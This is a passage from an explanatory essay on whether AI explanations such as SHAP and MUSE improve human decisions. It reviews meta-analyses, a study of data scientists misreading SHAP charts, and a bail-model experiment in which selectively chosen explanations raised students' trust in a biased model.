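A vendor might quote the figure in the first row, but it includes the benefit of the advice itself. The second row isolates the gain from the explanation, which is small. That gain was also smaller in studies with a lower risk of bias. It was 0.28 where the risk was high, 0.11 where there were some concerns, and 0.05 where the risk was low, which was not statistically significant. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals.

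An effect this small helps explain why single experiments disagree. A study would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09, but the comparisons in the meta-analysis averaged about 113 participants. Studies that small will often miss a real effect of 0.09, and those that detect it will tend to overstate its size.

Haag's average also covers very different tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments in which people classified texts with help from an AI. In one, they judged whether a text was deceptive, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. The paper argues that most of an explanation's possible value comes from helping people use information in the case itself. It estimates that using this information well could raise accuracy by roughly 10% in one task and 15% in the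 other, compared with seeing only the AI's prediction.

Text may differ from risk scores because readers can check an explanation of text for themselves. If an explanation points to a suspicious phrase, the reader can read the phrase and decide whether it is suspicious. The same was true of the wolf-and-husky photos, where anyone could see the snow. But a fraud reviewer who learns that the time of a payment added 0.1 to the score cannot check whether it should have.

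For loans, *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive…* describes the evidence on feature-based explanations as inconclusive. An explanation is most likely to improve a decision when the reader has information that the model lacks. For our loan applicant, SHAP attributes 0.325 of the 0.9 score to a stable income. If the form is correct, the loan officer learns nothing new from this about whether the applicant will repay. But if the officer has just heard that the applicant lost their job, the explanation shows that the score relies on an outdated fact. The officer can then correct the form and run the model again, which gives a new score of 0.1.

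People might also learn to use explanations over time, which a single session can't show. To learn, they would need feedback on whether their decisions were right, which experiments don't always include. A 2025 meta-analysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy*, lists ten studies that gave people feedback on their performance during the main task, and only some of those included explanations.

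Haag left out studies that asked people to predict the *model's* output, such as the 2019 tests of MUSE. Good results on that task don't show that explanations improve decisions, because someone can learn exactly when a bank's model will refuse a loan without getting better at judging who will repay.

### Misreading the chart

An explanation can also fail because people don't know what its numbers mean. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists, who should understand these numbers more easily than most readers. They first watched 11 participants explore an income model and a dataset with planted faults. For example, the researchers had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the model's predictions jumped at that age.

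Each participant used either SHAP or a *generalized additive model* (GAM), a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The 11 participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, and only four noticed the one with age. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One SHAP user ran a separate check and concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" The check agreed with SHAP because both reflected the same corrupted data.

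Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, again giving each one of the two tools. They asked what the axes of the charts represented. For explanations of single predictions, 5.6% described the score axis accurately and another 16.4% described it partly accurately. More than half didn't understand it at all, and often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the true labels. These figures combine the users of both tools. SHAP users answered fewer questions about the charts correctly than GAM users did.

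Describing an axis in words is harder than using a chart, so probably more than 5.6% of people could get something useful from the chart. But the mistake matters in practice, because a loan officer who took debt's 0.225 for a prediction would think our applicant had nearly failed, when the score was 0.9.

About half of those surveyed saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were still about as willing to deploy it as everyone else. Overall, about two thirds of participants leaned towards deploying the model. People with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were more cautious about deployment.

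The study is six years old, and the charts may have improved since then. However, Kaur et al. (2024) cite several studies in which practitioners and ordinary users misused such tools or trusted them too much. Anyone who gives SHAP charts to staff should ask a few employees what one of the bars means. This takes minutes, and wrong answers are easy to recognise.

### Trusting a model because of what the explanation leaves out

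People can also read an explanation correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani tested this with law students who knew something about how bail decisions work. They first asked 47 students which facts a bail model should and shouldn't use. The students objected most clearly to race and gender. The facts most students wanted it to use were earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court.

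The researchers then built the bail model described earlier, which used race and gender but ignored the two facts the students wanted. To explain it, they adapted MUSE to ban some features from the rules and favor rules that included others. They showed 41 of the students either the model's own rules or one of three explanations, chosen at random, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

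| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and the two wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with the two wanted features, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

All the students were judging the same model. Their written reasons mostly came down to whether race and gender appeared in the rules.

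The groups were small. The paper doesn't give their sizes, but the percentages fit 1 student out of 11, 1 out of 10, 7 out of 10 and 8 out of 9. Those add up to 40, so one student seems to be missing. If the counts are right, 2 of the 21 students who saw race and gender trusted the model, compared with 15 of the 19 who didn't see them. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

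The more detailed claims are weaker. The gap between 70% and 88% is a difference of one or two people, so it doesn't show that adding the wanted features increased trust. The paper's headline figure is that students were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model after seeing the most misleading explanation than after seeing the model itself. Because the groups were so small, the 95% interval for that figure is about 1.5 to 64.

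The students objected to race and gender whenever they could see them, and nothing in the other two explanations revealed that the model used them, so it would be unfair to call the students gullible. The researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but this didn't prevent the mistake. A plainer warning, such as "The model may use features that these rules don't mention," might work better, but the researchers didn't test one.

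The study also used only one model, a bad one. Without a second group judging a model that really did ignore race and gender, we can't tell whether explanations help people distinguish good models from bad ones. The students were answering a hypothetical question, and a court choosing a real system would presumably ask for more than one page of rules.

Six other students could explore the model interactively, for example by asking MUSE for rules grouped by race or gender to see how the model treated each group. Only one trusted the model. Six people are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is much closer to that of the students who saw the model itself than to that of the students who saw rules without race or gender. The result depended on the tool letting them ask about race and gender, because they could not have found those features by exploring if the researchers had banned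 them here too.
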